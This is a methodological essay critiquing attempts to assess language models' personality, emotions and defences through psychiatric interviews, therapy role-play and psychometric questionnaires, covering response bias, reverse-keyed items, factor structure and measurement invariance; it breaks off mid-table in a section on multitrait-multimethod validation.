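The first of these interviews appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on the model's abilities and risks that the company published with it. An outside psychiatrist interviewed an early snapshot of the model, saved during training, for about 20 hours. The psychiatrist took a psychodynamic approach, looking for unconscious patterns and emotional conflicts. Clients in this kind of therapy are encouraged to say whatever comes to mind, even if it is impolite or makes no sense.

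The findings read like a report on a conscientious, worried person. The psychiatrist described a "relatively healthy neurotic organization". In psychodynamic diagnosis, neurotic is the healthiest of three broad levels, above borderline and psychotic. The model's primary emotional states were curiosity and anxiety, and its secondary ones were grief, relief, embarrassment, optimism and exhaustion. It worried too much, monitored itself and complied compulsively, but its sense of reality and impulse control were good. Its core concerns were aloneness and discontinuity, uncertainty about its identity, and a compulsion to perform and earn its worth. Only mild identity diffusion, an unsteady sense of who one is, pointed towards the borderline level.

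The psychiatrist also found the model "hyper-attuned" to the therapist's every word. This is a reason for more caution about the other findings, because a model that follows every cue may supply the inner conflicts and defences that a psychodynamic therapist looks for.

Anthropic cautions that the psychiatrist used psychodynamic concepts to interpret the conversations and did not take them as evidence that the model's underlying processes are the same as in people. It adds that the assessment was exploratory, that its implications for real behaviour are hard to predict, and that the model has no life history in the usual sense. Without a life history, much of psychodynamic theory does not apply, because it traces an adult's conflicts to early relationships.

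The model also remembers nothing from one context window to the next. The psychiatrist worked in blocks of four to six hours, each in a single context window, so 20 hours comes to between three and five blocks, and the model started each one with no memory of the others. If the same concerns came up in every block, that would be evidence of reliability across occasions, which is hard to get with a human client who remembers the last session. But Anthropic reports only one overall picture rather than findings for each block. It also reports that the model's control of its emotions improved as sessions progressed. Within a block, the model could have been building on the earlier conversation and following the pattern of written accounts of therapy, in which clients tend to get better.

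With only one psychiatrist, we can't measure agreement between raters or separate what the model contributed from what the psychiatrist did. Another finding in the same system card suggests that this matters. Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems could have welfare, held 259 interviews with two intermediate snapshots of Mythos Preview. It found that the model expressed equanimity about its ephemeral nature, whereas the psychiatrist listed discontinuity among the model's core concerns. Both could be right, because people can return often to a subject and still discuss it calmly. The difference may also come from the snapshots. Having a second psychiatrist read the first one's transcripts would have been an easy way to narrow down the explanations.

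Anthropic then lists what one might expect of the model in real use. Some of these expectations are testable claims about its dispositions, such as that it will be mildly rigid instead of adapting to every user, and that it will probably evaluate its own behaviour accurately. Another is that it will function at a high level while carrying distress rooted in a fear of failure, and will probably suppress this distress to perform. This is much harder to test, because the prediction looks right if the model sounds distressed, and if the model sounds calm and works well, one can say it is suppressing the distress. To make the claim falsifiable, someone would have to look for the distress inside the model or say in advance which tasks it should disrupt.

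### Counting defences

The psychiatrist then designed a test that could be run on several models. It has 475 emotionally charged or neutral prompts, each answered in a single response. Of these, 400 are meant to provoke one of eight defences: rationalisation, intellectualisation, reaction formation (expressing the opposite of a feeling), displacement (redirecting it to a safer target), projection, denial, splitting (treating people as all good or all bad) and undoing (trying to cancel an unwelcome thought or act). The other 75 are controls, some factual and some emotional, with no conflict to defend against. Claude Sonnet 4.6, another Anthropic model, scored the responses against a clinical rubric.

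| Model | Responses scored as using a defence |
|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 15% |
| Opus 4.1 | 11% |
| Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | 4% each |
| Mythos Preview | 2% |

Anthropic reads the 2 percent as a sign of good functioning and few maladaptive traits. The judge found intellectualisation more often than any other defence. Newer models showed a similar improvement on a separate count of the defences Anthropic classes as immature (undoing, splitting, denial and displacement).

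The fall from 15 percent to 2 percent is too large to be chance, but the last step, from 4 percent to 2 percent, may be chance. If the percentages refer to the 400 targeted prompts, 4 percent is about 16 responses and 2 percent about eight. If the responses are independent, two models with the same underlying rate would differ by at least that much roughly one time in ten.

The larger worry is that the judge, Sonnet 4.6, may be biased. It comes from the same developer as the models it scored, and it may rate responses like its own as free of defences. Newer Claude models probably resemble it more than Opus 4 does, so this bias alone could produce a falling trend. More runs of the same judge can't reveal this kind of shared rater bias. Anthropic does not report how often clinicians agreed with the judge, or how often the judge found defences in the controls, where there should have been almost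 none. Several clinicians could label a few hundred responses from all five models without knowing which model wrote each one, and a judge from another developer could score the whole set. If the trend held up in both checks, it would be a solid result about how these responses read.

Even then, it wouldn't show whether the models have any feelings to defend against. A model could score 2 percent because it faces its feelings openly, because it has none to avoid, or because its training rewarded responses that acknowledge emotion before giving advice.

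The interviews and the test are also hard to compare. In the interviews, the psychiatrist counted intellectualisation as part of a "mature and healthy" defensive style, but the test included it among the maladaptive defences it was meant to detect. The interviews and the test may also have used different versions of the model. Anthropic states that its evaluations used the final snapshot unless it notes otherwise, and it notes an early snapshot only for the interviews.

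### Three chatbots as clients

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini play the client in therapy, a procedure they call PsAIch (Psychometric AI Characterisation). First, a researcher playing the therapist asked questions from a public list of 100 therapy questions and offered reassurance such as "You can fully trust me as your therapist". Then the chatbots, still in the client's role, answered more than 20 questionnaires on anxiety, depression, autism, compulsions, dissociation, shame, personality and other topics.

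The chatbots described their training as a life story. Gemini compared pre-training to "waking up in a room where a billion televisions are on at once". It described learning from human feedback as an adolescence with strict parents, and testers' attempts to trick it as gaslighting. Grok described "invisible walls". ChatGPT's answers were more guarded, but they described shame at giving unreliable answers. The researchers had not suggested any of these stories. They also tried Claude, which repeatedly declined the role, said it had no feelings and turned the conversation back to the user.

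The questionnaire scores depended heavily on how the questions were presented. The GAD-7 is a seven-question measure of anxiety, scored from 0 to 21. In people, a score of 5 to 9 indicates mild anxiety, 10 to 14 moderate anxiety, and 15 or more severe anxiety.

| Chatbot and mode | One question at a time | Whole questionnaire at once |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Extended Thinking | 12 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, Standard | 7 | 0 |
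| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast Beta | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 |

On a worry questionnaire scored from 16 (least worry) to 80 (most), ChatGPT's Extended Thinking mode scored 80 when given the questions one at a time and 16 when given them all at once. Khadangi and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Grok often recognised a complete questionnaire and then gave healthy answers, whereas Gemini often recognised it and still reported symptoms.

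The scores also do not fit together as they would in people. All three chatbots scored low on neuroticism, the personality trait of being prone to worry and distress, but a person with Gemini Pro's anxiety scores would almost certainly score high on it. If the anxiety and personality questionnaires measured in Gemini what they measure in people, their results should not conflict this much.

Khadangi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots have a stable "alignment conflict schema", a pattern of output centred on the tension between being useful, being evaluated and being constrained. They say they use the term to describe behaviour and make no claim about consciousness, suffering or any particular representation inside the model. In their subtitle, however, they say the method will "Reveal Internal Conflict". Someone who reads only the title will expect a claim about what causes the behaviour,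 and the dispute over the study is mostly about that claim.

### Do therapy questions just produce therapy answers?

Alternatively, therapy questions may simply elicit therapy-like text. According to TV Azteca's *¿Y si la IA también necesitara terapia?*, the Oxford researcher Andrey Kormilitzin objects that the answers reflect the many psychological texts and therapy transcripts in the training data rather than real internal states. HMP Global's *Can AI Chatbots Experience Trauma?*, a summary of a news report in *Nature*, attributes similar doubts to many researchers. A model trained on thousands of first-person accounts of therapy has learned to treat a client's early years as important, and when asked about its own, it can only describe its training.

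Khadangi and colleagues accept that the script is readily available, but reply that it doesn't explain why the models keep producing the same few themes out of all the stories a client could tell, or why those themes persist when the setting changes. To support this, they ran 525 further sessions with five versions of the three chatbots and coded the answers for eleven motifs, including shame, replaceability, constraints and references to training. The coding was blind to the experimental condition, but they leave coding by an independent team to later work, so we don't know whether other readers would find the same motifs. The five versions did not include Gemini 3.0 Pro, which had produced many of the most extreme questionnaire scores.

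In the first experiment, half of the sessions were continuous conversations, and in the other half every question went to a fresh chat. The total number of motifs hardly differed between the two (0.13 standard deviations, 95 percent confidence interval −0.15 to 0.41). The stories therefore don't depend on a long conversation in which the model's answers grow more distressed, although motifs did become more frequent as continuous conversations went on. This doesn't answer Kormilitzin's objection, because each fresh chat began with the same instructions as the continuous conversation, so a model in the therapy condition was told every time that it was the client.

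Khadangi and colleagues also stress that the first answers contained 2.33 motifs on average whether or not the chat was later reset. The two conditions were identical up to that point, so there was little reason for the averages to differ. The motifs do appear straight away, but the first question asks what stands out about the model's earliest "days", and later ones ask about its recurring fear, its inner critic and a time it failed. No question mentions training, but several assume that the client has fears and failures to talk about.

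Other experiments were less like therapy. When the researchers banned words such as "training" and "developers", the share of answers with explicit training language fell from 17.1 percent to 1.1 percent, while the share with shame stayed at about 43 percent. When they told the models to write in the third person and avoid emotional language, shame disappeared from all 175 answers, but 60 percent still mentioned training. In a mock performance review with no therapist, 51 percent of answers mentioned training.

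Khadangi and colleagues take this as evidence that the same content persists while its emotional tone changes. But this content is mostly true and unremarkable. Developers do train, evaluate and constrain language models, and a model that answers questions about itself accurately will mention this in a therapy session, a performance review or a job interview. We would not say that an accountant who mentions exams and deadlines in all three has a conflict about accountancy. The shame and fear would make it a conflict, but they depended much more on the setting than the content did.

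In the last experiment, the interviewer was warm, was neutral, followed a cognitive therapy script, or invited the model to point out when talk of feelings would be misleading. After 13 questions, every model took the GAD-7 one item at a time.

| Interviewer's style | Average GAD-7 score | Sessions in the moderate or severe range |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy | 14.0 | 96% |
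| Neutral | 0.04 | 0% |
| Invites the model to reject talk of feelings | 0.00 | 0% |

Each style had 25 sessions, though the model refused to answer in one session of the last style. The cognitive therapy script may have raised the scores by itself, because it followed every answer with an instruction to find a "global negative belief" in what the model had just written. The questionnaire also required the models to report how often each problem had bothered them over the last two weeks. They had no record of that period, because the chats had just begun and the researchers had switched memory off.

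The warm interviewer might have drawn out anxiety that the neutral one missed, since people tell a kind therapist things they would keep from a stranger. Khadangi and colleagues give a practical version of this argument, warning that neutral safety tests will miss what users see in intimate conversations. That warning is sound whatever produces the answers. But the scores don't show whether the warm interviewer drew out hidden anxiety or led the model to make it up. To tell the difference, researchers would need some sign of anxiety that the interviewer's manner doesn't directly prompt, such as more mistakes or refusals on an unrelated task. Khadangi and colleagues propose experiments of this kind for the future.

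They nevertheless conclude that the role-play explanation cannot account for the full pattern. Their own summary of ten tests is less decisive. They rate the stable schema as consistent with nine of the tests. They rate role-play as consistent with three, mixed or undecided on seven, and inconsistent with none.

A more direct test would change the client's identity. In every session, the researchers told the chatbot to answer as itself, which limits the themes it can sensibly choose. They could instead ask ChatGPT to play the client as Gemini, or as a lighthouse that engineers are about to automate. If ChatGPT also describes feeling judged, constrained and replaceable when it plays the lighthouse, these themes come from combining a therapy setting with facts about the client. If ChatGPT reproduces Gemini's darker story when it plays Gemini, a model can produce that story without being Gemini.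 Khadangi and colleagues list alternative model identities among the controls future studies should add.

### Answers that training supplies

A model might also give an answer about itself because its developer trained it to during post-training. This differs from Kormilitzin's objection, which concerns text that people wrote about themselves. The answer could be the same in every setting because the developer wanted it to be, and we should then expect the stability that Khadangi and colleagues count in favour of their schema.

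The best evidence comes from Eleos's interviews with Mythos Preview. Anthropic trains its models towards Claude's constitution, a document that describes how the company wants them to behave and includes a section on Claude's nature. Eleos found that the model's behaviour and its stated beliefs about itself "closely reflect" that section. The model usually qualified mentions of emotion with "something that functions like", and when it claimed to be observing its own states, it reliably added that it could not verify the report.

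Claude refused to be a client in PsAIch, which Khadangi and colleagues treat as a product policy that other companies could copy. If so, "I have no feelings" from one chatbot may be as much a product of training as "I feel ashamed" from another, and neither is good evidence about what goes on inside the models. The psychiatrist, by contrast, had about 20 hours of conversation with another Claude model.

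This evidence is limited, because the model would also closely match the constitution if Anthropic had described its models correctly. Nor does training someone to give an answer make it false. Parents teach children to say "I'm tired", and children are often tired when they say it. But a model may give a trained answer whether or not it is in the state it describes. To test this, researchers could train copies of one model on conflicting descriptions of its nature and then interview them. If each copy repeats its own description, the interviews show what the copies were taught to say about themselves. Comparing versions saved before and after each stage of training, which Khadangi and colleagues recommend, would show when the stories first appear.

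The psychiatrist's findings are partly open to the same objection. Curiosity was one of the two primary affects, and Eleos found that the model's descriptions of its identity include curiosity. Anxiety is harder to explain as a trained answer, because few companies would deliberately build an anxious assistant. It could still be a by-product of rewarding caution and self-correction, or a response to a therapist who was looking for it.

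### Sorting the conclusions

The two projects produced conclusions of very different kinds, often within a single paragraph.

| Conclusion | Kind of claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| In interviews, Mythos Preview resembles a fairly healthy, worried client | Descriptive | One psychiatrist's judgement, with no second rater |
| Newer Claude models respond less defensively to charged prompts | Descriptive | A large difference, but only according to a Claude judge |
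| Mythos Preview will be mildly rigid with users | Dispositional | A forecast from the interviews, which the assessment did not test |
| Mythos Preview suppresses distress | Explanatory, and experiential if "distress" means a feeling | The psychiatrist's interpretation |
| ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini report anxiety to warm interviewers and almost none to neutral ones | Dispositional | 100 sessions with a very large difference |
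| They mention training and constraints in many settings | Dispositional | Several experiments, with no independent coding |
| An internal conflict produces their stories | Explanatory | None that rules out role-play or trained answers |

The best-supported conclusion in the table is that the interviewer's manner changes a chatbot's answers. Before diagnosing a chatbot, a psychiatrist should therefore have a colleague repeat the interview in a different manner.

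## Testing whether questionnaire answers have the structure found in people

A questionnaire can reduce the interviewer's influence by giving every model the same questions in the same words, but the way it is presented can still affect the scores. In the therapy study, the chatbots' anxiety scores changed when they saw the whole questionnaire at once. Scores can mislead even when the set-up stays the same, because a personality questionnaire relies on certain answers going together under the influence of one trait. Psychologists have checked this for people, but anyone who gives the questionnaire to language models has to check it again.

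### Agreeing with opposite statements

A person who agrees with "I am outgoing" should disagree with the reverse-keyed item "I am reserved". Scoring flips the answers to reverse-keyed items, so someone who agrees equally with both statements gets a moderate extraversion score that doesn't show the contradiction.

Language models often contradict themselves in this way. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave three models a 50-item questionnaire and calculated each one's "agree bias", which is the average score on forward-keyed items minus the average on reverse-keyed items after flipping. A program that always answers 5 has an agree bias of 4. About a million people who had taken the questionnaire online had an average bias close to 0. GPT-4 had a bias of 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had about 1.5. GPT-4 was within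 the human range, but 89 percent of people had a lower bias.

Those models are now old. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, and compared them with 20,993 people. They used a questionnaire of 300 statements about the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They gave each model each statement in a fresh chat. For each trait, they correlated respondents' average answers to the forward-keyed statements with their average answers to the reverse-keyed ones, before reversing any scores. The correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Without the five models that gave the same number for every statement, the model correlations still ranged from +0.55 to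 +0.74.

The sign matters because of what it implies about the differences between respondents. Let θ be a respondent's trait level and b a response bias, a tendency to prefer one end of the scale whatever the statement. On a five-point scale, the two averages should then be roughly:

forward average = θ + b

reverse average = 6 − θ + b

The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, and the bias moves them in the same direction. Their correlation r is therefore negative when respondents differ mostly in the trait and positive when they differ mostly in the bias. If trait and bias are unrelated, the share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + r) / 2. For neuroticism, r was +0.68 in models and −0.82 in people, so bias accounts for 84 percent of the variation between models and 9 percent of the variation between people. Across all five traits, the shares were 81 to 90 percent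 for models and 9 to 16 percent for people.

This is the questionnaire's version of shared rater bias, with a model's answers in place of the raters.

The percentages describe differences between models, so they don't prove that models have no traits. If every developer had made its assistant equally agreeable, the assistants' scores would differ only because of bias, even on a perfect test. But such assistants should all score high on agreeableness, whereas Meyer and colleagues found that models clustered near the midpoint of every trait. The sample also contains less information than 56 unrelated models would, because it includes several sizes of the same model family.

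The ten proprietary models were less biased than the 46 open ones. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but was about twice the human median on openness and extraversion. Among the open models, bias fell only slightly with size, and not significantly for any trait.

Meyer and colleagues don't know what causes the bias. Eagerness to please would fit the agree bias of 2023, but it can't explain why some models in the larger panel leaned towards the low end of the scale. A model's tendency to give flattering answers about itself can't explain the bias either, because it would lead the model to accept "I am kind" and reject "I am cruel", and this would count as trait variation.

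### High consistency without a trait

Testers usually check whether a questionnaire's items go together by calculating Cronbach's alpha. For k items whose average correlation with one another is r̄, it is:

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

Meyer and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.61 between items in models when all or nearly all of an instrument's items were forward-keyed. Ten items with that average correlation have an alpha of 0.94, which most psychologists would consider excellent. But the study had added 24 measures of risk-taking to the five personality scales, and the resulting 29 instruments had very different proportions of reverse-keyed items. The models' consistency fell sharply as this proportion rose, with a correlation of −0.95 across the instruments, compared with −0.41 in people. On fully balanced instruments, the items hardly correlated, and on one task alpha was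 −0.52.

If every item on a questionnaire points the same way, a model that leans towards answering 4 will be very consistent. A high alpha on such a questionnaire therefore provides almost no evidence about the model.

Replacing questionnaires with choice tasks doesn't remove the problem. If option B is always the riskier of two lotteries, a model that tends to pick B regardless of what it offers will appear to seek risk. Meyer and colleagues found that the bias was, if anything, worse on such tasks than on questionnaires.

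A tester could even pick a model's personality profile in advance by choosing which items to score. When Meyer and colleagues scored each model once from forward-keyed items and once from reverse-keyed items, the two profiles often differed widely. Their index of average bias was 0.09 for the average human profile, 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open ones.

Expert panels can use reverse-keyed items too. If every line on a rating sheet counts towards the Adult ("asks for facts", "stays calm"), therapists who like a response may tick them all. Some lines should count against the Adult, such as "gives a verdict before it has the facts". For questionnaires, Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier remedy, which is to keep the statements and reverse the answer scale for half of them, but nobody has tested this.

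### Factors, loadings and intercepts

Reverse-keyed items expose one kind of bias, while factor analysis examines the whole pattern of answers. It uses the correlations between all pairs of items to look for a small number of underlying factors that could produce them. People who say they start conversations also tend to say they enjoy company, and people who say they follow a schedule also tend to say they finish tasks, but answers to the first pair are only weakly correlated with answers to the second. Factor analysis would sort these four statements into two groups, corresponding to the traits psychologists call extraversion and conscientiousness.

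The measurement equation behind this, which Sühr and colleagues set out in their 2026 position paper, is:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept is the answer we expect from someone whose trait level is zero. The loading is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. Error covers everything else that affects the answer.

Measurement invariance, in the strict sense, means that a person and a model with the same trait level are equally likely to give each answer. Psychologists test for it in steps because some comparisons require more invariance than others. Lin (2026) applies the usual three levels of invariance to language models in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*.

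| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What testers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Whether both groups have the same set of traits |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How far respondents in each group differ on a trait |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The groups' average scores |

Here is an invented example of what goes wrong without the third level. Conscientiousness runs from 0 to 4, and people and models answer "I check my work" on a scale from 1 to 5. The loading is 0.5 in both groups, but the intercept is 2 for people and 3 for models, perhaps because post-training rewards models for sounding careful. People with an average conscientiousness of 3 give an average answer of 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. Models with an average conscientiousness of 1 give 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. A tester who looks only at the answers concludes that the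 two groups are equally conscientious, although the people are two units higher on average.

Different loadings for people and models distort comparisons within a group. If the loading were 0.5 for people and 0.1 for models, two people who were two units apart on the trait would differ by a full point in their answers. Two models the same distance apart would differ by only 0.2 points, and the tester would think them nearly identical. If the loading were zero, the answer would contain no information about the trait.

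Lin points out that comparing models may raise the question of invariance, which describing a single model doesn't. For example, the claim "Claude is more conscientious than GPT" assumes that the items measure conscientiousness the same way in both models.

Some psychologists think the strict requirement is too demanding even for studies of people. According to *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), researchers who compare cultures disagree about whether comparisons need to meet it, and one widely used index of values fails the test across countries. But that dispute is mainly about the scalar level, and language models tend to fail at the first step.

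### How well the human factors fit

Factor analysis needs many respondents who differ from one another, which is hard to arrange with models. When Sühr and colleagues gave their three models a newer Big Five questionnaire without assigning characters, the answers varied too little to analyse, even at higher temperatures. They therefore had the models answer as 100 different characters, each described in a few lines such as "I love to hike".

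In people, this questionnaire's items separate into five clean groups, with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items at opposite ends of each factor. None of the models produced this pattern in any version of the experiment. GPT-4 partly separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items. In a version without characters, the researchers fixed the first answer and let the model continue. Llama 2's answers in that version formed two groups instead of five.

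A sample of 100 is small for 60 items, so we should expect some disorder even in people's answers. The experiment is also narrower than its title suggests, because the respondents were characters played by the models. The missing structure shows that these models were poor at simulating a varied human population. It is weaker evidence about the assistant that answers without an assigned role, because that assistant's answers hardly varied.

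Peereboom and colleagues (2025) also failed to recover the intended factors. According to Lin's summary, the factors they found depended more on the items' scoring direction than on their content. We would expect this if response bias dominates, because bias groups the forward-keyed items and separates them from the reverse-keyed ones.

The PERSIST project collected more than two million responses from 25 open models and found that personality scores were unstable when testers reordered or reworded the questions or included earlier conversation. Factor loadings estimated from one ordering of the questions may therefore not hold for another.

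According to Lin's review, the structure can also fail if post-training makes a model endorse nearly everything that sounds desirable, because kindness, diligence and calm then merge into one general factor. Alpha would be high in this case too.

### Scores that move when the character changes

Other researchers have concluded that human questionnaires do work on language models. In *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, Serapio-García and colleagues (2025) studied 18 models and reported reliable and valid measurements. They also reported that the measured personality affected other text the models wrote. In an earlier version, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), the group described changing a model's personality using 104 adjectives that mark the high and low ends of each trait, such as "talkative" and "silent"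 for extraversion. They did this only with four Flan-PaLM models whose answers had already been reliable enough.

Meyer and colleagues think that such reliability figures need another look. But response bias is unlikely to explain the good reliability here, because it lowers consistency on a balanced questionnaire, and the group's questionnaire has roughly equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items for each trait. Differences among the respondents are a more likely explanation. A talkative character and a silent one differ enormously in the trait, so trait differences can outweigh the bias. Meyer and colleagues tested models without characters, which had few trait differences. Both results can be right because they concern different populations.

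Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025), in *MindShift*, rely on prompted characters more openly. They adapted the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical questionnaire with 567 true-or-false statements. They took 100 short character descriptions and added to each a sentence meant to raise or lower the score on one of 15 scales. A sentence meant to raise the depression score strongly, for instance, has the character say that it has no illusions about success. In large instruction-tuned models, scores rose 98 to 100 percent of the time after a sentence meant to raise them strongly, and fell 95 to 97 percent of the time after one meant to lower them. Alpha was around 0.8 for most models, about the same as in people. They conclude that the MMPI is "a valid tool for assessing personality traits in large language models".

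The MMPI has an advantage over most questionnaires because it includes validity scales, which are designed to detect careless or insincere answers. These scales flagged a model that had answered "true" to 96 percent of the statements, and Vasiliuk and colleagues excluded it.

When people take the MMPI, being able to change one's score on request is a problem. An actor who studies a depressed character can answer as that character would, and the score is then evidence that the actor understood the part. The models' scores likewise varied because a sentence in the prompt varied, which is not the kind of cause that Borsboom requires. The result supports the claim that the questionnaire registers which character a prompted model is playing. It also shows that large models are very good at answering in character, which is a useful skill, but it doesn't show that a model has a level of depression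 when the prompt doesn't specify one.

The researchers also made the task easy by writing the sentences to match the scales. A harder test would describe a character's life without naming the trait. The character might be a man who has lost his job and stopped returning his friends' calls. If the model had learned how these traits work in people, the depression score should rise, and scores on the other scales should rise only as much as they do in people with a similar history.

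MMPI scores for models don't carry their clinical meaning. Average scores differed so much between people and models that Vasiliuk and colleagues recalculated the norms from 41 language models. On the new norms, 50 is the average for those models and their characters, and 60 is one standard deviation above it. A depression score of 70 therefore means that a character's score is unusually high among model characters, whereas a patient's score is compared with those of other people.

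### Rebuilding the instrument

If models' answers lack the structure found in people, Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the fault lies in the models or in the questions. Statements such as "I like to go to parties" assume a body and a social life, and a model that answers them erratically might answer better questions consistently. Lin treats a failed test as a reason to revise the instrument or rename the construct, then test again. He advises removing wording that only makes sense for people and tying the questions to observable outputs. For example, "I keep my room tidy" might become "I recalculate a total before I report it."

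Asking different questions can change the verdict. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, dropped questionnaires altogether and had ten open models rate words. The models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 kinds of scale, such as how pleasant, how concrete or how moral each word is, and produced 74.9 million ratings. Kriegmair and Wulff then split each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + model-and-word combination + noise

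The model term is a general lean towards high or low numbers, which is the response bias that distorts questionnaire results. The combination term measures how a particular model departs from the others on a particular word. It accounted for 16.9 percent of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8 percent for pleasantness to 34 percent for whether a word seems masculine or feminine. A model's departures on one scale were also easier to predict from its own departures on the other scales than from other models' departures. The models therefore differ consistently in some way that a general lean can't explain.

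The differences between models may still not be personality. The model term is a fixed amount, so it doesn't remove other rating habits. For instance, a model that favours the extremes of a scale will rate good words higher and bad words lower than other models do, and this will appear as individuality in the analysis. Kriegmair and Wulff also leave open whether the differences predict anything the models do elsewhere.

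Another approach is to look for traits in how a model handles adjectives. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (2024) used a method related to factor analysis and found five dimensions that resemble the Big Five. One groups "kind", "helpful", "generous" and "warm". Others match less closely, with "nervous" and "anxious" grouped with "creative", and "haphazard" with "shy" and "relaxed". Psychologists found the Big Five partly by studying the words people use for one another, so a model trained on those words might be expected to reproduce the five traits. The result shows that the model has learned which descriptions go together in people. To find out which traits distinguish language models from one another, researchers would have to describe many models and analyse those descriptions.

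Analyzing text that models write freely avoids the fixed answer options of a questionnaire. According to Didenko and colleagues, Trhlik and colleagues (2026) used a separate program to classify emotions and Big Five traits in text that nine models wrote in five settings. They then checked whether the settings ranked the models in the same order. Agreement averaged 0.66 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), but ranged from 0.36 to 0.90 depending on the trait. Comparing models across settings may therefore be worthwhile for only some traits.

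GYROval, Didenko and colleagues' own instrument, replaces self-descriptions with 224 short scenarios, each offering two defensible choices, one more traditional than the other. The scores of twenty models shifted by more than 20 percent of the scale depending on how the researchers framed the question, but the models' ranking stayed similar across topics, roles, two languages and two temperatures. If this holds up, testers could tell which of two models is more traditional, even though neither model's score would be meaningful on its own.

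Questionnaires built for models need the same checks as human questionnaires, and GYROval has a weakness that reverse-keyed items would have prevented. Didenko and colleagues could tell from the wording which option counted towards the score in 141 of the scenarios, and in 129 of these it was the second one. They did not swap the order of the options in the main study. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore score high on every topic and in both languages, and its rank would be stable. An earlier pilot found no substantial effect of order, but its details are missing, and they plan to repeat the test with the options swapped.

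### What a "dominant attachment style" rests on

Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 22 models 11 questionnaires in Russian, including one on attachment that DeepSeek-R1 did not answer. Of the other 21 models, 17 had "secure" as their dominant style. Three were fearful-avoidant, which combines a wish for closeness with fear of it, and one was anxious-preoccupied.

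This resembles the therapists' verdict in the opening example, but it comes from a questionnaire instead of a panel. The questionnaire is a quiz from Thais Gibson's popular guide to relationships, and the Russian version comes from a translation of the book. The prompt began, "You are a human taking a psychological questionnaire," and told the model to imagine typical situations and give the first answer that came to mind. Fedorinina and colleagues chose this prompt because it produced the fewest refusals and the most usable answers. That is a sensible way to collect data, but it means the respondent was a person the model had to make up.

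The models' own explanations fit this reading. Many said they had simulated an emotionally balanced person and avoided extreme answers. The model o4-mini said it had no real self to base a preference on, so it had always answered "1". Such explanations may be inaccurate, as Fedorinina and colleagues acknowledge, but here they agree with what the prompt asked for. Eighteen of the 22 models also had raised scores on a lie scale, which in people indicates an attempt to look good.

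Some of the results have the structure we would expect in people. The four models without a secure style also had higher scores for depression, anxiety and neuroticism. On the Big Five questionnaire, alpha was between 0.75 and 0.89 even though some items are reverse-keyed, so these models can't simply have been favouring one end of the scale. They may have answered consistently because they saw all the items together, and some explanations mentioned avoiding contradictions between answers. However, response bias still dominated when Meyer and colleagues let open models see earlier items, so the newer models in this study may also be better at the task. In either case, a model that keeps an invented person's answers consistent will produce a high alpha.

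Fedorinina and colleagues also asked 15 people to fill in the questionnaires and have the chatbot they normally used do the same. Across 40 scales, each user's scores correlated with their chatbot's at between 0.44 and 0.88, which they take as evidence that models partly adapt to their users. But almost everyone scores high on some scales and low on others, so a user's scores would probably also correlate with those of a stranger's chatbot. The paper doesn't compare users with other users' chatbots to check this. On the attachment quiz alone, users' and chatbots' scores were not significantly associated.

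Calling one attachment style "dominant" reduces several scores to one label, which is the same whether secure attachment led by a wide margin or by a single point. Fedorinina and colleagues repeated the quiz at different temperatures, which shows how often chance changes the answers, but not whether the label would stay the same if the questions were reordered, items were reverse-keyed or the prompt let the model answer as an AI system.

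If a panel of attachment therapists also called these 17 models secure, the quiz would add little evidence for that label. Post-training for a warm, balanced manner could lead the therapists to choose it and could also produce quiz answers that describe an invented warm, balanced person. The two methods would then agree because of the same training, whether or not the models have anything like an attachment style.

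## Testing whether the label predicts behaviour

People who call a model "secure" or "Adult" usually expect it to behave in a certain way in new conversations. Neither a panel's agreement nor a questionnaire tests this expectation, even if both produce the same label. To test it, researchers have to record what the model does in new situations and compare that with the behaviour the label predicts.

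In psychology, convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct, such as the agreement between test X and an established anxiety questionnaire. Discriminant evidence is the lack of a strong correlation between measures of different constructs. X, for example, had almost no correlation with social class. Predictive evidence is a correlation between the test score and behaviour that researchers observe later, in situations that weren't used to calculate the score.

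### Crossing traits with methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a table for checking convergent and discriminant evidence together. Researchers measure at least two traits with at least two methods, then correlate every score with every other. They need more than one method because any score depends partly on the method, so two questionnaire scores may agree just because both come from questionnaires.

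Suppose researchers measure caution and warmth in 200 models. They give each model a questionnaire, have experts rate its transcripts, and record its choices between a safe and a risky plan and between a consoling and a brisk reply. The correlations in this invented table are calculated across models. Those in bold are between different measures of the same trait.

| | Caution, self-report | Warmth, self-report | Caution, experts | Warmth, experts | Caution, choices |
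|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, self-report | 0.60 | | | | |
| Caution, experts | **0.15** | 0.00 | | | |
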